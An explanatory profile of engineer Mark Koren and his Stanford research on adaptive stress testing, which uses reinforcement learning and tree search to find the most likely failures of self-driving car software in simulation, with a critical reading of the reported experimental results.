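# Mark Koren: Career and Research on Validating Autonomous Systems

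## Who is Mark Koren, and what does the public record show about his career?

Mark Koren is an engineer whose published research is on finding failures in autonomous systems, mainly self-driving cars, before anyone relies on them. He earned a PhD in Aeronautics and Astronautics at Stanford University in 2021 under Mykel Kochenderfer. Most of his papers are about adaptive stress testing (AST), a method in which a learning algorithm searches a simulator for the most likely way a system can fail. Other researchers first used AST on an aircraft collision avoidance system, and Koren's work extended it to cars.

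The earliest dated item in Koren's public record is a 2018 paper for the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, an engineering conference. The version posted a year later, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), lists him in Stanford's aeronautics and astronautics department. He shared the main credit equally with Saud Alsaif, who was in electrical engineering at Stanford. Kochenderfer was the last of the four authors.

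Kochenderfer directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), which studies algorithms for making safe, efficient decisions in uncertain, changing environments. Its applications include air traffic control, unmanned aircraft and automated driving, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Mykel Kochenderfer*. Before joining the Stanford faculty in 2013, he worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on the research behind ACAS X, an international standard for aircraft collision avoidance. That background probably explains why Koren earned a doctorate largely about cars in an aerospace department.

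Koren's other papers followed at a rate of one or two a year. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) was written for a conference on intelligent transportation. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2019) set out the method in general form in a workshop paper, *The adaptive stress testing formulation*. A paper on searching without expert hints appeared in 2020. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) applied the method in DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator made by the chip company NVIDIA, where Ahmed Nassar worked. Koren still gave Stanford as his address.

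*Mark Koren*, his entry on the bibliographic site CSAuthors, lists nine papers from 2018 to 2022. Two are the preprint and journal version of the same survey, so the list contains eight distinct papers. It omits a paper Koren wrote with Xiaobai Ma and others on the AST Toolbox, a software package for adaptive stress testing.

Koren finished his doctorate in 2021 with a dissertation called *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*. Kochenderfer supervised it, and J. Christian Gerdes, Ritchie Lee and Dorsa Sadigh were also advisors. The Stanford library record also lists Gerdes and Lee as members of the degree committee. Lee had co-authored the 2018 paper and the earlier aircraft work on which it built. The dissertation collects the papers, with two new ways of running the search, a way to reduce computationally demanding simulation, and the Toolbox.

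The one later publication on record is Reuel, Koren and colleagues (2022), *Using Adaptive Stress Testing to Identify Paths to Ethical Dilemmas*, which applies the method to situations in which an autonomous system has no clearly ethical option left. Searches for Koren's education before Stanford, and for any employer after it, found no page that clearly refers to him.

The searches also found no statement in his own name about AI risk beyond autonomous vehicles and similar systems. The closest is a report on AI developers in general, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which lists him nineteenth of 59 authors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argues that ethics principles are not enough, and that developers should make claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy precise enough for outsiders to check. Its recommendations include third-party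 audits, shared reports of AI incidents, and audit trails for safety-critical systems, so that a regulator could, for instance, trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident.

It is hard to tell how much of this reflects Koren's own opinion. According to a footnote, listed authors other than the five lead authors do not necessarily agree with everything in the report. Koren is also not on the attendee list for the April 2019 workshop where the project began, so he presumably joined during the writing. He is probably the same Mark Koren, because the report gives his affiliation as Stanford's Center for AI Safety, and Stanford University lists Kochenderfer as a co-director of that center since 2018.

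### The case for testing in simulation

Validation means gathering evidence, before deployment, that a system behaves safely in the conditions it will meet. For a self-driving car, the main possible sources of evidence are mathematical proof, road testing, and simulation. Koren argued in the dissertation that proof and road testing fall short, so testers have to settle for approximate answers from simulation.

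A proof would be the best evidence, since it would cover every situation its assumptions allow, but the number of situations makes a proof difficult. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer attribute the difficulty to the many other actors an autonomous system deals with, the many variables needed to describe them, and the system's own complicated decision rules.

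Even a simple driving scenario can have too many possible runs to check one by one. In the 2018 experiments, a car approaches a crosswalk with one pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. Six numbers per time step describe the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's sensor readings. A run took up to 100 steps, or 600 numbers. If each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^600 possible runs of that length. Proof methods can do much better than this count suggests because they do not have to check each case separately, but Koren judged them intractable for most of the systems he had in mind.

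Road testing, by contrast, is as realistic as possible, but almost none of the miles driven contain a failure. The dissertation cites some experts' proposal that autonomous vehicles should not be considered safe enough until they crash only once in a billion miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year. If the cars exactly met the standard, the fleet would crash about once every 46 years.

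Showing that they meet it takes longer still. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm), where r is the crash rate per mile. For 95% confidence that r is no higher than one in a billion, the fleet has to drive about three billion miles without a crash, because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05. That would take the fleet 137 years. A fleet of 1,000 cars would need nearly 14 years, and any significant change to the software in that time would cast doubt on the miles already driven.

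The same arithmetic shows that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If the cars were ten times worse than the standard, with a crash every 100 million miles, the fleet of 100 would still have about an 80% chance of going a year without a crash.

These figures somewhat understate the value of road testing, because engineers also learn from near misses and from times when a safety driver has to take over. Koren and colleagues expected road tests to be part of any case for a car's safety, and objected only that the tests alone cover too few of the critical situations. Stanford HAI, in an article about the survey Koren co-wrote, called road tests "the ultimate arbiter of safety" but noted that they usually come at the end of the design process and put lives at risk.

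A simulator removes the danger and most of the waiting, but its results are only as good as its models of sensors, vehicles and people. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer distinguished high-fidelity simulators, which model sensors and physical motion in detail and run the car's full software, from low-fidelity ones, which leave out most or all of this. A crude simulator can produce spurious failures, which are crashes that the real car would never have. It can presumably also miss real failures, which is worse because nobody is then prompted to look for them. The word "approximate" in the dissertation's title is therefore a real concession, because simulation can provide evidence that a car is dangerous and some evidence that it is safe, but it cannot guarantee safety.

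### The basic concepts, at a crosswalk

A crosswalk scenario from Koren's experiments helps explain the rest of his work. A car drives at 25 miles per hour along a two-lane neighborhood road as a pedestrian a few steps from its lane starts to cross. The driving software is the system under test, whose failures the tester is trying to find. It receives noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed and decides whether to brake. Everything else is the environment, which the tester controls by setting the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the errors in the measured position and speed. A collision can therefore result from the pedestrian's behavior, faulty sensing, or both.

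The system or simulator may be a black box, which means the tester can run it but cannot see its internal state. At the crosswalk, the tester can start the simulation, feed in the pedestrian's next movement, and learn whether a collision has occurred and how likely that movement was. This limited access is mostly a practical advantage, because a car company's simulator may be enormous and confidential, and a method that needs only these exchanges will work without anyone having to open the simulator up.

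Falsification is the search for an example in which a system breaks a safety requirement. If the requirement is that the car never hits a pedestrian, one simulated collision shows that the car violates it, at least in simulation. A search that finds no collision does not prove that the car meets the requirement, because it may have missed scenarios that cause one.

Koren pointed out that in large, continuous environments it is almost always possible to force a failure. If a pedestrian dives under the wheels at the last moment, the car will hit them however good its software is, and an engineer learns nothing from the collision. Koren therefore looked for the most likely failure, the one in which people and sensors depart least from their normal behavior. An engineer can act on a failure like that, such as a collision with a pedestrian who walked a little faster than usual.

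Testers can look for likely failures by drawing the pedestrian's movements at random, with ordinary movements coming up more often, and waiting for a crash. This method, called direct Monte Carlo sampling, has the same problem as the road tests because a decent car rarely crashes in a realistic simulation either. If one approach in ten million ended in a collision, the tester could expect to simulate about ten million approaches to see one. To steer the search, Koren and colleagues described the tester's task as a Markov decision process.

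A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. It has four main parts:

- a state s, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian;
- an action a, which the decision-maker chooses at each step;
- a reward R(s, a), a number that measures how good that choice was;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′.

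The "Markov" condition is that once the positions and speeds are known, earlier events, such as how the pedestrian got there, make no further difference.

It is natural to assume that the decision-maker here is the car. In Koren's work it is the tester. The actions are the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors, and the car's software is part of the world that responds to them. A rule for choosing actions, which researchers call a policy and write as π, is thus a recipe for making trouble for the car. The worth of a policy from a given state is the reward it earns now plus the rewards it can expect later:

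V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The second term matters a lot at a crosswalk, where a pedestrian's small change of pace in the first second brings no immediate reward but may be why the car and the pedestrian reach the same spot four seconds later. V(s) includes later rewards, so the early step gets some of the credit.

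A computer can solve this equation directly when a problem has a handful of states, but not when a run has 600 continuous numbers. Reinforcement learning instead learns by trial which actions bring the highest total reward. The algorithm plays out a run, adds up the rewards, and shifts its later choices towards the actions that earned more. No one has to specify the car's weak spot in advance, but the algorithm needs a simulator that it can run many thousands of times and a reward that ranks one failed attempt above another. Much of Koren's research went into what to do when either is missing.

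## How does adaptive stress testing find a vehicle's most likely failure?

Adaptive stress testing began with aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby traffic and instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude when another aircraft comes too close.

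The prototype was compiled software, and the testers could not see or reset its internal state, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. A generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same integer, called a seed. If the tester picks a seed at each step, the list of seeds fixes every random event in the encounter, such as a pilot's turns and climbs. Replaying the list up to any step recreates that moment, so a search can explore lists of seeds without looking inside the software.

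Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the aircraft work more fully in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and found them in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The starting positions were already dangerous and the search pushed towards failure, so these figures are not accident rates. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

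One of the three-aircraft failures was a real design problem. The software coordinated aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds failures that matter to engineers. The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, and the aviation standards body RTCA accepted the system in September 2018.

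### The problem and the reward

The method looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. If E is the set of states that count as failures, such as collisions, the problem is to choose actions a₀, …, aₜ that

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where P is the probability of the whole run and sₜ is its last state. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey that Koren co-wrote, distinguished this from two related tasks. Falsification accepts any run that ends in E, however improbable. Failure probability estimation asks how likely the system is to fail at all, which means accounting for every such run.

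Koren looked for the most likely failure because a tester can almost always force an unlikely one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gives another reason: the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. But this bound applies to each run separately, and a huge number of individually improbable runs can still add up to a substantial risk. The search can also settle on a failure that is only the most likely of its kind, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledged, and then there is no bound. In the 2021 paper, Koren and colleagues stated that the method does not aim to estimate the total probability of failure.

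The tester needs only three functions from the simulator:

- **Initialize** resets the simulation to its starting state.
- **Step** applies one action, moves time forward, and returns the probability of that step and whether the new state is in E.
- **IsTerminal** returns true if the run has reached a failure or the time limit T.

The solver is the algorithm that chooses the actions. At the crosswalk, it might start by making the pedestrian speed up slightly and adding ten centimeters to the car's reading of the pedestrian's position. Step applies these changes, and the car's software responds. A reward function then turns Step's outputs into a number, which the solver uses to improve its later choices. A rollout is one complete run from the starting state to a failure or the time limit.

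The 2021 paper gives the reward as follows:

- 0 if the state is in E;
- −∞ if the run reaches the time limit without a failure;
- log P(aₜ | sₜ) at every other step.

The reward uses a logarithm because reinforcement learning adds rewards, whereas the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If two steps have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the pair has a probability of 0.1. The natural logarithms of 0.5 and 0.2 are −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. The failure with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable one.

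Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) give the last term of this formula the opposite sign, −log P, in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. That sign would reward the solver for choosing improbable actions. But they write that more likely actions get a smaller penalty, so the minus sign is almost certainly a typo.

An infinite penalty also gives every run the same score until the solver finds its first crash, so the solver cannot distinguish a near miss from a run in which the pedestrian wandered off. In the 2018 experiments, Koren and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty with −10,000 minus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. If distance is in meters, a run that ends with the car 1 meter from the nearest pedestrian scores about −11,000, and one that ends with the car 5 meters away scores about −15,000. Koren called this kind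 of extra guidance a heuristic reward.

Without such guidance, the reward at each step can steer the solver away from failures. Koren and Kochenderfer pointed out that a well-designed car fails only after a series of unlikely events, so a solver rewarded more for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a crash.

### The 2018 crosswalk experiment

Koren and colleagues adapted the method to cars using the crosswalk scenario. The car ran a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a vehicle in its lane at a safe distance behind the one ahead. The modified version treated the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Because a person crossing has almost no speed along the road, the car braked to a stop.

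The car does not react to people until they step into the road, which Koren and colleagues knew made it unsafe. They wanted to see whether the search could expose bad driving, so the experiment is evidence about the search but little evidence about real self-driving cars.

They tried three scenarios, in which every pedestrian started at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 meters per second:

1. One pedestrian starts 2 meters from the center of the car's lane.
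2. One pedestrian starts 4 meters away.
3. Two pedestrians cross from opposite sides, starting 2 and 5 meters away.

The experiment compared two solvers, each of which controlled the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the aircraft studies had used, builds a tree of possible action sequences and samples the promising branches more often. At each branching point, it picks the action a with the highest value of

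Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the solver's estimate of the total reward after taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the solver has visited that state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried action a there. The second term is large for actions the solver has rarely tried, so the solver keeps checking them, and the constant c sets how strongly the term favors them. As in the aircraft work, each action was a seed.

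The other solver used deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network chooses the actions. The network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the solver draws the pedestrians' movements and the sensor errors from it. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to favor the actions that did better than expected. Unlike MCTS, this solver needed access to the simulator's internal state.

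Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios. The table gives the results Koren and colleagues reported. A reward closer to zero means the pedestrians and sensors behaved more normally leading up to the collision.

| Scenario | MCTS calls to Step | MCTS reward | MCTS reward without sensor noise | DRL calls to Step | DRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
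| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

According to the paper's text, DRL made less than 1% as many simulator calls as MCTS. That is true in scenarios 1 and 3, at about 0.16% and 0.06%, but in scenario 2 the figure is about 43%.

The MCTS counts also represent more than one search. Koren and colleagues averaged the calls over 100 runs, then multiplied by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. They described no such scaling for DRL. A single MCTS run averaged 4.91 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Compared with a single MCTS run, DRL used about one-sixth as many calls in scenario 1 and one-sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but about 43 times as many in scenario 2.

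Even this comparison is imperfect, because the MCTS count stops when the solver first finds a collision, while the DRL count seems to cover all of training. DRL was probably more efficient on the two harder problems, but by much less than the headline figure suggests.

The evidence that DRL found better failures is stronger, since its reward was higher in every scenario. Much of the reward gap in scenario 1 came from sensor noise. MCTS could not easily reduce the sensor errors to zero, probably because one seed set all the random values in a step together, and small errors added up over a long run. Without the noise, the gap shrinks from 69 points to 9. The MCTS pedestrian also almost stopped and then turned sharply into the car, while the DRL pedestrian followed a smoother path.

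### Distance in place of probability

The rewards in the table are not actually log-probabilities. Koren and colleagues used a stand-in based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a value lies from its expected value, scaled by its normal variation. When the components of an action vary independently, the distance is

M = √(Σ (aᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²)

where μᵢ is the expected value of component i and σᵢ is its standard deviation. A pedestrian whose acceleration is one standard deviation from normal, with everything else as expected, has M = 1.

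The experiments modeled these actions with a normal distribution, for which the log-likelihood of a step is −M²/2 plus a constant. A reward that matched the log-likelihood exactly would therefore use the squared distance, M². The 2018 paper used −log(1 + M), and *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* changed this to −M. The AST Toolbox's example driving reward also uses −M (*Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*).

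All of these rank the actions within a single step correctly, because each gets worse as M grows. Errors appear when the solver adds up several steps. The following three-step runs are invented to show the effect.

| Distances at the three steps | Total cost under log(1 + M) | Total cost under M | Gaussian log-likelihood, omitting the shared constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.08 | 3 | −1.5 |
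| 7, 0, 0 | 2.08 | 7 | −24.5 |
| 2.5, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 | −3.125 |

The 2018 penalty is the same for the first two runs, although the first is about ten billion times as likely. The later penalty ranks those two correctly, but it is smaller for the third run than for the first, even though the first is about five times as likely. Both penalties are too small for one large deviation compared with several small ones, so they can favor a pedestrian who makes a single sudden lunge over one who drifts gradually off course.

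It is unclear how much this affected the published results, because very different runs can have the same total reward. DRL's reward of −1.7 in scenario 2 could come from a single step at a distance of about 4.5 or from fifty steps at about 0.035 each. Their log-likelihoods, again omitting the constant, are about −10 and −0.03. Koren and colleagues did call the distance a proxy, but their claim that DRL found "more likely" failures strictly applies only to that proxy. The smoother path in scenario 1 suggests that DRL's failure there was in fact more likely.

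Even an exact log-likelihood would depend on the underlying model of normal behavior. For two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model built from a large body of radar data. They judged that some sudden, aggressive maneuvers were even rarer than the model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings of nearby traffic that real pilots receive.

The pedestrian model was much cruder. On average, a pedestrian kept walking at the same speed in the same direction, whatever the car did. The researchers chose the amount of variation themselves and left a more realistic model to future work. The "most likely" failures in the 2018 results are therefore the most likely ones for this simplified pedestrian.

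### Failures that are not the car's fault

Koren and colleagues acknowledged that many of these crashes are no use for improving the car. They blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3. Only scenario 2 exposed a fault in the car. The pedestrian did little more than keep walking, and the car hit them because it did not look for people approaching from beyond the curb. Koren and colleagues suggested extending the area the car monitors.

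Even a search for the most likely failure may return a collision that no driver could avoid, because the reward measures how unusual the surroundings are and doesn't account for what the car could have done. That result could be mildly good news about the car if the search were thorough enough to have found any more likely crash that was the car's fault.

Koren and colleagues proposed narrowing E to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) took its definition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. Under RSS, a party is to blame if it does not respond properly once a situation becomes dangerous.

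The definition of danger includes a minimum safe distance. For a car with no reaction delay approaching something that is not moving along the road, this distance is v²/(2b), where v is the car's speed and b is its braking rate. At 25 miles per hour and the experiment's braking rate, that is about 9 meters. A one-second delay would raise it to about 22 meters. These settings can therefore change who is to blame, and Corso and colleagues warned industrial users to choose them with care. They set the delay to zero because their simulated car had none.

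They then counted a collision as a failure only if the car had driven improperly for more than a set fraction of the time steps. They also replaced the distance heuristic with the fraction of time steps in which the car drove improperly, so the solver was rewarded for provoking bad driving before it found a crash. In 1,000 runs with the ordinary reward, most of the collisions were not the car's fault. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

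This result follows partly from the new reward, which no longer treats a crash as a success if the car was blameless. But it does show that the solver could find the kind of failure an engineer wants to find. In one, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

The method also tended to find the same failure repeatedly, so Corso and colleagues added a bonus for crashes whose paths differed from those of the best failures found so far. To compare two paths, they divided each into the same number of segments, took the average position in each segment, and measured the average distance between matching positions.

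They tested the bonus with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted a failure if the lead car came too close to a pedestrian or to the other car. With the ordinary reward, a pedestrian caused all 25 failures the search returned, typically by walking up to a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, a pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25, but in 4 the lead car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car followed the lead car too closely.

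With the added reward for variety, a crash can receive a higher total by being different, so the failure with the highest reward is no longer necessarily the most likely one. The tester has to decide how much likelihood to give up for variety. The blame rule needs the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian throughout the run, which the original Step function does not return. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

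## What did Koren's doctoral research add to the method?

The 2018 deep reinforcement learning solver found crashes but was awkward to use. It needed the simulator's internal state, searched from only one starting position, relied on the distance heuristic, and took hundreds of thousands of simulator steps. Koren worked on these problems in three papers between 2019 and 2021.

### Many starting positions

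Whether a car hits a pedestrian can depend on where each of them starts. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* describes the start of a run with five numbers: two for the pedestrian's position, and one each for the pedestrian's walking speed, the car's distance from the crosswalk, and the car's speed. The car could start 26 to 44 meters from the crosswalk at 19 to 31 miles per hour.

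The 2018 solver had to be retrained for every set of starting conditions. A tester could divide each of the five ranges in two and train one solver at the center of each resulting cell, which would take 2⁵ = 32 solvers. That grid is crude, because each cell spans almost 9 meters of the car's starting distance. Dividing each range into three parts would take 3⁵ = 243 solvers, and ten parts would take 100,000.

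Koren's solution was a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the run so far, called a hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the network receives the starting state and its own previous action, then chooses the next action. Like the list of seeds in the aircraft work, the starting state and past actions determine the whole run so far, so the network does not need the simulator's internal state. This would fail if the driving software had randomness that the tester could not control.

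During training, each rollout starts from a random point in the five ranges, so one network learns to handle all five ranges. Koren compared this general solver with three other kinds of solver that he trained separately at each of the 32 cell centers: Monte Carlo tree search, the 2018 solver, and a recurrent network without the starting state as an input. He tested the general solver at the same centers and then at random points within each cell, keeping the best crash from each cell.

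| Solver | Cells with a crash, out of 32 | Average crash reward | Best crash reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| 2018 DRL solver | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent, trained separately | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| General, at cell centers | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| General, sampled within cells | 32 | −134 | −92 |

The perfect score in the last row is not comparable with the others, because sampling gave the general solver extra attempts in each cell. At the cell centers, the general solver found crashes in 25 cells, while the separately trained recurrent solvers found them in 30. Its better average reward there may also be misleading, because the average presumably covers only the crashes each solver found and would improve if a solver missed the hardest cells.

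The best rewards are stronger evidence for the general solver. Its best crash at the cell centers scored −99, compared with −126 for the next best solver. Sampling within the cells then found a crash that scored −92, which a search of the centers alone would have missed.

The general solver also leveled off after about 100 iterations, or rounds of training, while the 32 separate recurrent solvers were still improving after a combined 500, or about 16 each. Sharing the training clearly saves effort, but the separate solvers might have caught up with more training. The amount of simulation is also uncertain, because the 2019 paper describes a batch of 500,000 steps as 1,000 rollouts of at most 50 steps, which would total no more than 50,000.

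None of the three papers reports repeated training runs. Reinforcement learning depends on random initial settings and random actions, so a second run can give quite different results, and some of the gap between 25 and 30 cells could be due to chance.

### Searching without a heuristic

The distance heuristic works at a crosswalk because it is obvious what counts as getting closer to a crash. For other systems, a useful heuristic may be hard or impossible to write down. Researchers call a task like this a hard-exploration problem because the rewards give the learner little help in reaching its goal.

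A standard test is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb down ladders and a rope and jump over a skull to reach the first key. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

Two habits make such games hard for learning algorithms, as Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, argued. The algorithms lose track of promising places they have reached, and when they try to go back, their own random experiments knock them off course. Go-explore keeps an archive of "cells", each of which stands for a group of similar situations and stores a route to one of them. It then repeats four steps:

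1. Pick a cell, favoring the promising ones.
2. Return to it without any experimenting on the way.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Store any new cells, and any better routes to old ones.

Go-explore scored over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous record. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) added a test that more closely resembles Koren's problem, in which a simulated robot arm received a reward only if it put an object on a particular shelf. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Koren used to train his networks from 2020, earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-explore found a way to reach each of the four shelves.

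In the Atari version, go-explore grouped situations by what was on the screen. A tester with a black-box simulator has no equivalent, so Koren and Kochenderfer defined a cell by the step number and a rounded version of the action at that step. To return to a cell, their solver replays the stored actions from the beginning.

This keeps the simulator a black box, but the cells can group very different situations. A pedestrian one meter from the car and another five meters away share a cell if the solver's latest action was similar at the same step. Without a heuristic, the solver may keep the route with the more ordinary behavior and discard the one closer to a crash.

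The solver picks cells at random, with probabilities in proportion to a score. Leaving out two small constants, the score is

score(c) = v(c) × (1 + 0.1/√n₁ + 0.3/√n₂)

where v(c) is the estimated value of continuing from cell c, n₁ is the number of times the solver has started from it, and n₂ is the number of times it has visited it. The solver therefore favors promising cells, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

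Go-explore's second stage uses the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen had developed. The algorithm trains a network starting from a point just before the end of a recorded success. Once the network does well from there, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the network can complete the whole run.

Salimans and Chen illustrated the benefit with a walk along a cliff, where at each step one of two actions is correct and the other makes the learner fall off and start again. A learner that always starts at the beginning needs on the order of 2ᴺ random steps to complete an N-step walk once. A learner that works backward from the end has only one new action to learn at a time and needs on the order of N² steps in total. For a 20-step walk, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million.

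Koren and Kochenderfer used a crash found by another solver as the recorded "success" and tried to turn it into a more likely crash. They also moved the starting point back after a fixed number of training rounds, whether or not the network had matched the recording, so a tester knows in advance how much computation training will take. The original algorithm had needed 128 graphics processors for two weeks to learn Montezuma's Revenge.

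They tried three versions of the crosswalk, each lasting up to five seconds. The hard version had the same starting positions as the medium one but twice as many decisions.

| Scenario | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Heuristic | DRL | MCTS | Go-explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | 50 | Yes | Likeliest crash | Crash | Least likely crash |
| Medium | 6 m | 50 | No | None | Likelier crash | Crash |
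| Hard | 6 m | 100 | No | None | None | Crash |

The backward algorithm improved every crash it started from. In the easy scenario, where ordinary behavior leads to a collision and the best possible reward is 0, it brought the rewards for the DRL and MCTS crashes very close to 0. Go-explore's improved crash was still worse than the one DRL had found without the backward algorithm. In the medium scenario, MCTS followed by the backward algorithm did best. The evidence in favor of go-explore itself therefore comes from the hard scenario.

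DRL and MCTS failed there within a small budget of 100 iterations each, with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulator steps, as it did in 2019, each solver had 50,000 steps, or about 500 full-length runs of the hard scenario. The 2018 DRL solver had used at least 800,000 steps, with the heuristic to help it, so a longer search might have found the crash.

The backward algorithm was trained for another 100 iterations with batches ten times as large. Koren and Kochenderfer did not report giving the original solvers the same extra training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from working backward rather than from the additional data.

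All three papers also lack a comparison with purely random search, which can be hard to beat. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated another group's study in which reinforcement learning had outperformed random testing. The advantage disappeared once they fixed a flaw in how the study measured collisions, though a redesigned learner beat random testing.

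The simple driving model makes this gap more serious. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the Intelligent Driver Model, the basis of Koren's simulated car, in a highway scenario with random sensor noise. It crashed in 40.1% of runs. If Koren's car crashed nearly as easily at the crosswalk, random search might have worked well there too. But adaptive stress testing also found crashes in a commercial truck planner that did not crash in any of 2,000 random runs, so the method can find failures when random search finds none.

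### Expensive simulators

A search that takes 50,000 steps is no trouble in a toy simulator, but in a detailed one it can take days. Koren and colleagues therefore looked for a crash in a low-fidelity simulator first and used it to guide the high-fidelity search:

1. The DRL solver finds a crash in the cheap simulator.
2. The tester replays its actions in the costly simulator to produce a demonstration, which may or may not end in a crash.
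3. The backward algorithm starts ten steps before the end of the demonstration and trains in the costly simulator. Whenever a batch of rollouts includes a crash, the starting point moves back four steps.
4. If training reaches its limit without a crash, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the algorithm rejects the original crash as spurious.

The network varies its actions during training, so it can find a crash that resembles the demonstration without matching it exactly. The first rollouts are short because they begin near the end of the demonstration. In theory, the algorithm can therefore often reject a spurious crash with little computation, but the paper gives no example of a rejected crash or of how much computation a rejection took. A rejection means only that the search found no similar crash, so the algorithm could reject a real failure.

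Koren and colleagues measured the savings in four studies at the crosswalk, each with a different gap between the two simulators:

- **Time:** the cheap simulator moved in steps of half a second instead of a tenth.
- **Dynamics:** the cheap simulator rounded positions, speeds and other state variables to one decimal place.
- **Tracker:** the cheap simulator left out the filter that smooths the car's noisy measurements.
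- **Perception:** the costly simulator gave the car a simulated lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and software that turned the readings into a map of occupied space. The cheap simulator was the detailed one from the earlier studies.

Koren and his co-authors ran the backward algorithm both with a new network and with one already trained in the low-fidelity simulator. They couldn't reuse the trained network in the perception study because the two simulators used actions of different sizes.

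| Study | Cheap steps | Costly steps, new network | Costly steps, reused network | Costly steps, direct search | Break-even cost of a cheap step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 | 1.16 |
| Dynamics | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 | 0.77 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 | 0.375 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | – | 135,000 | 1.29 |

The method needed between 5% and 44% as many high-fidelity steps as a direct search, but these percentages ignore the low-fidelity steps. The last column, which is not in the paper, takes them into account. It gives the compute per low-fidelity step, as a fraction of that per high-fidelity step, at which the two approaches use the same total compute. The figures are for the reused network where there was one. In the tracker study, the method saved 44,800 − 2,750 = 42,050 high-fidelity steps but added 112,000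 low-fidelity ones. It therefore saves compute only if a low-fidelity step uses less than 42,050 / 112,000, or about 0.375, of the compute of a high-fidelity one.

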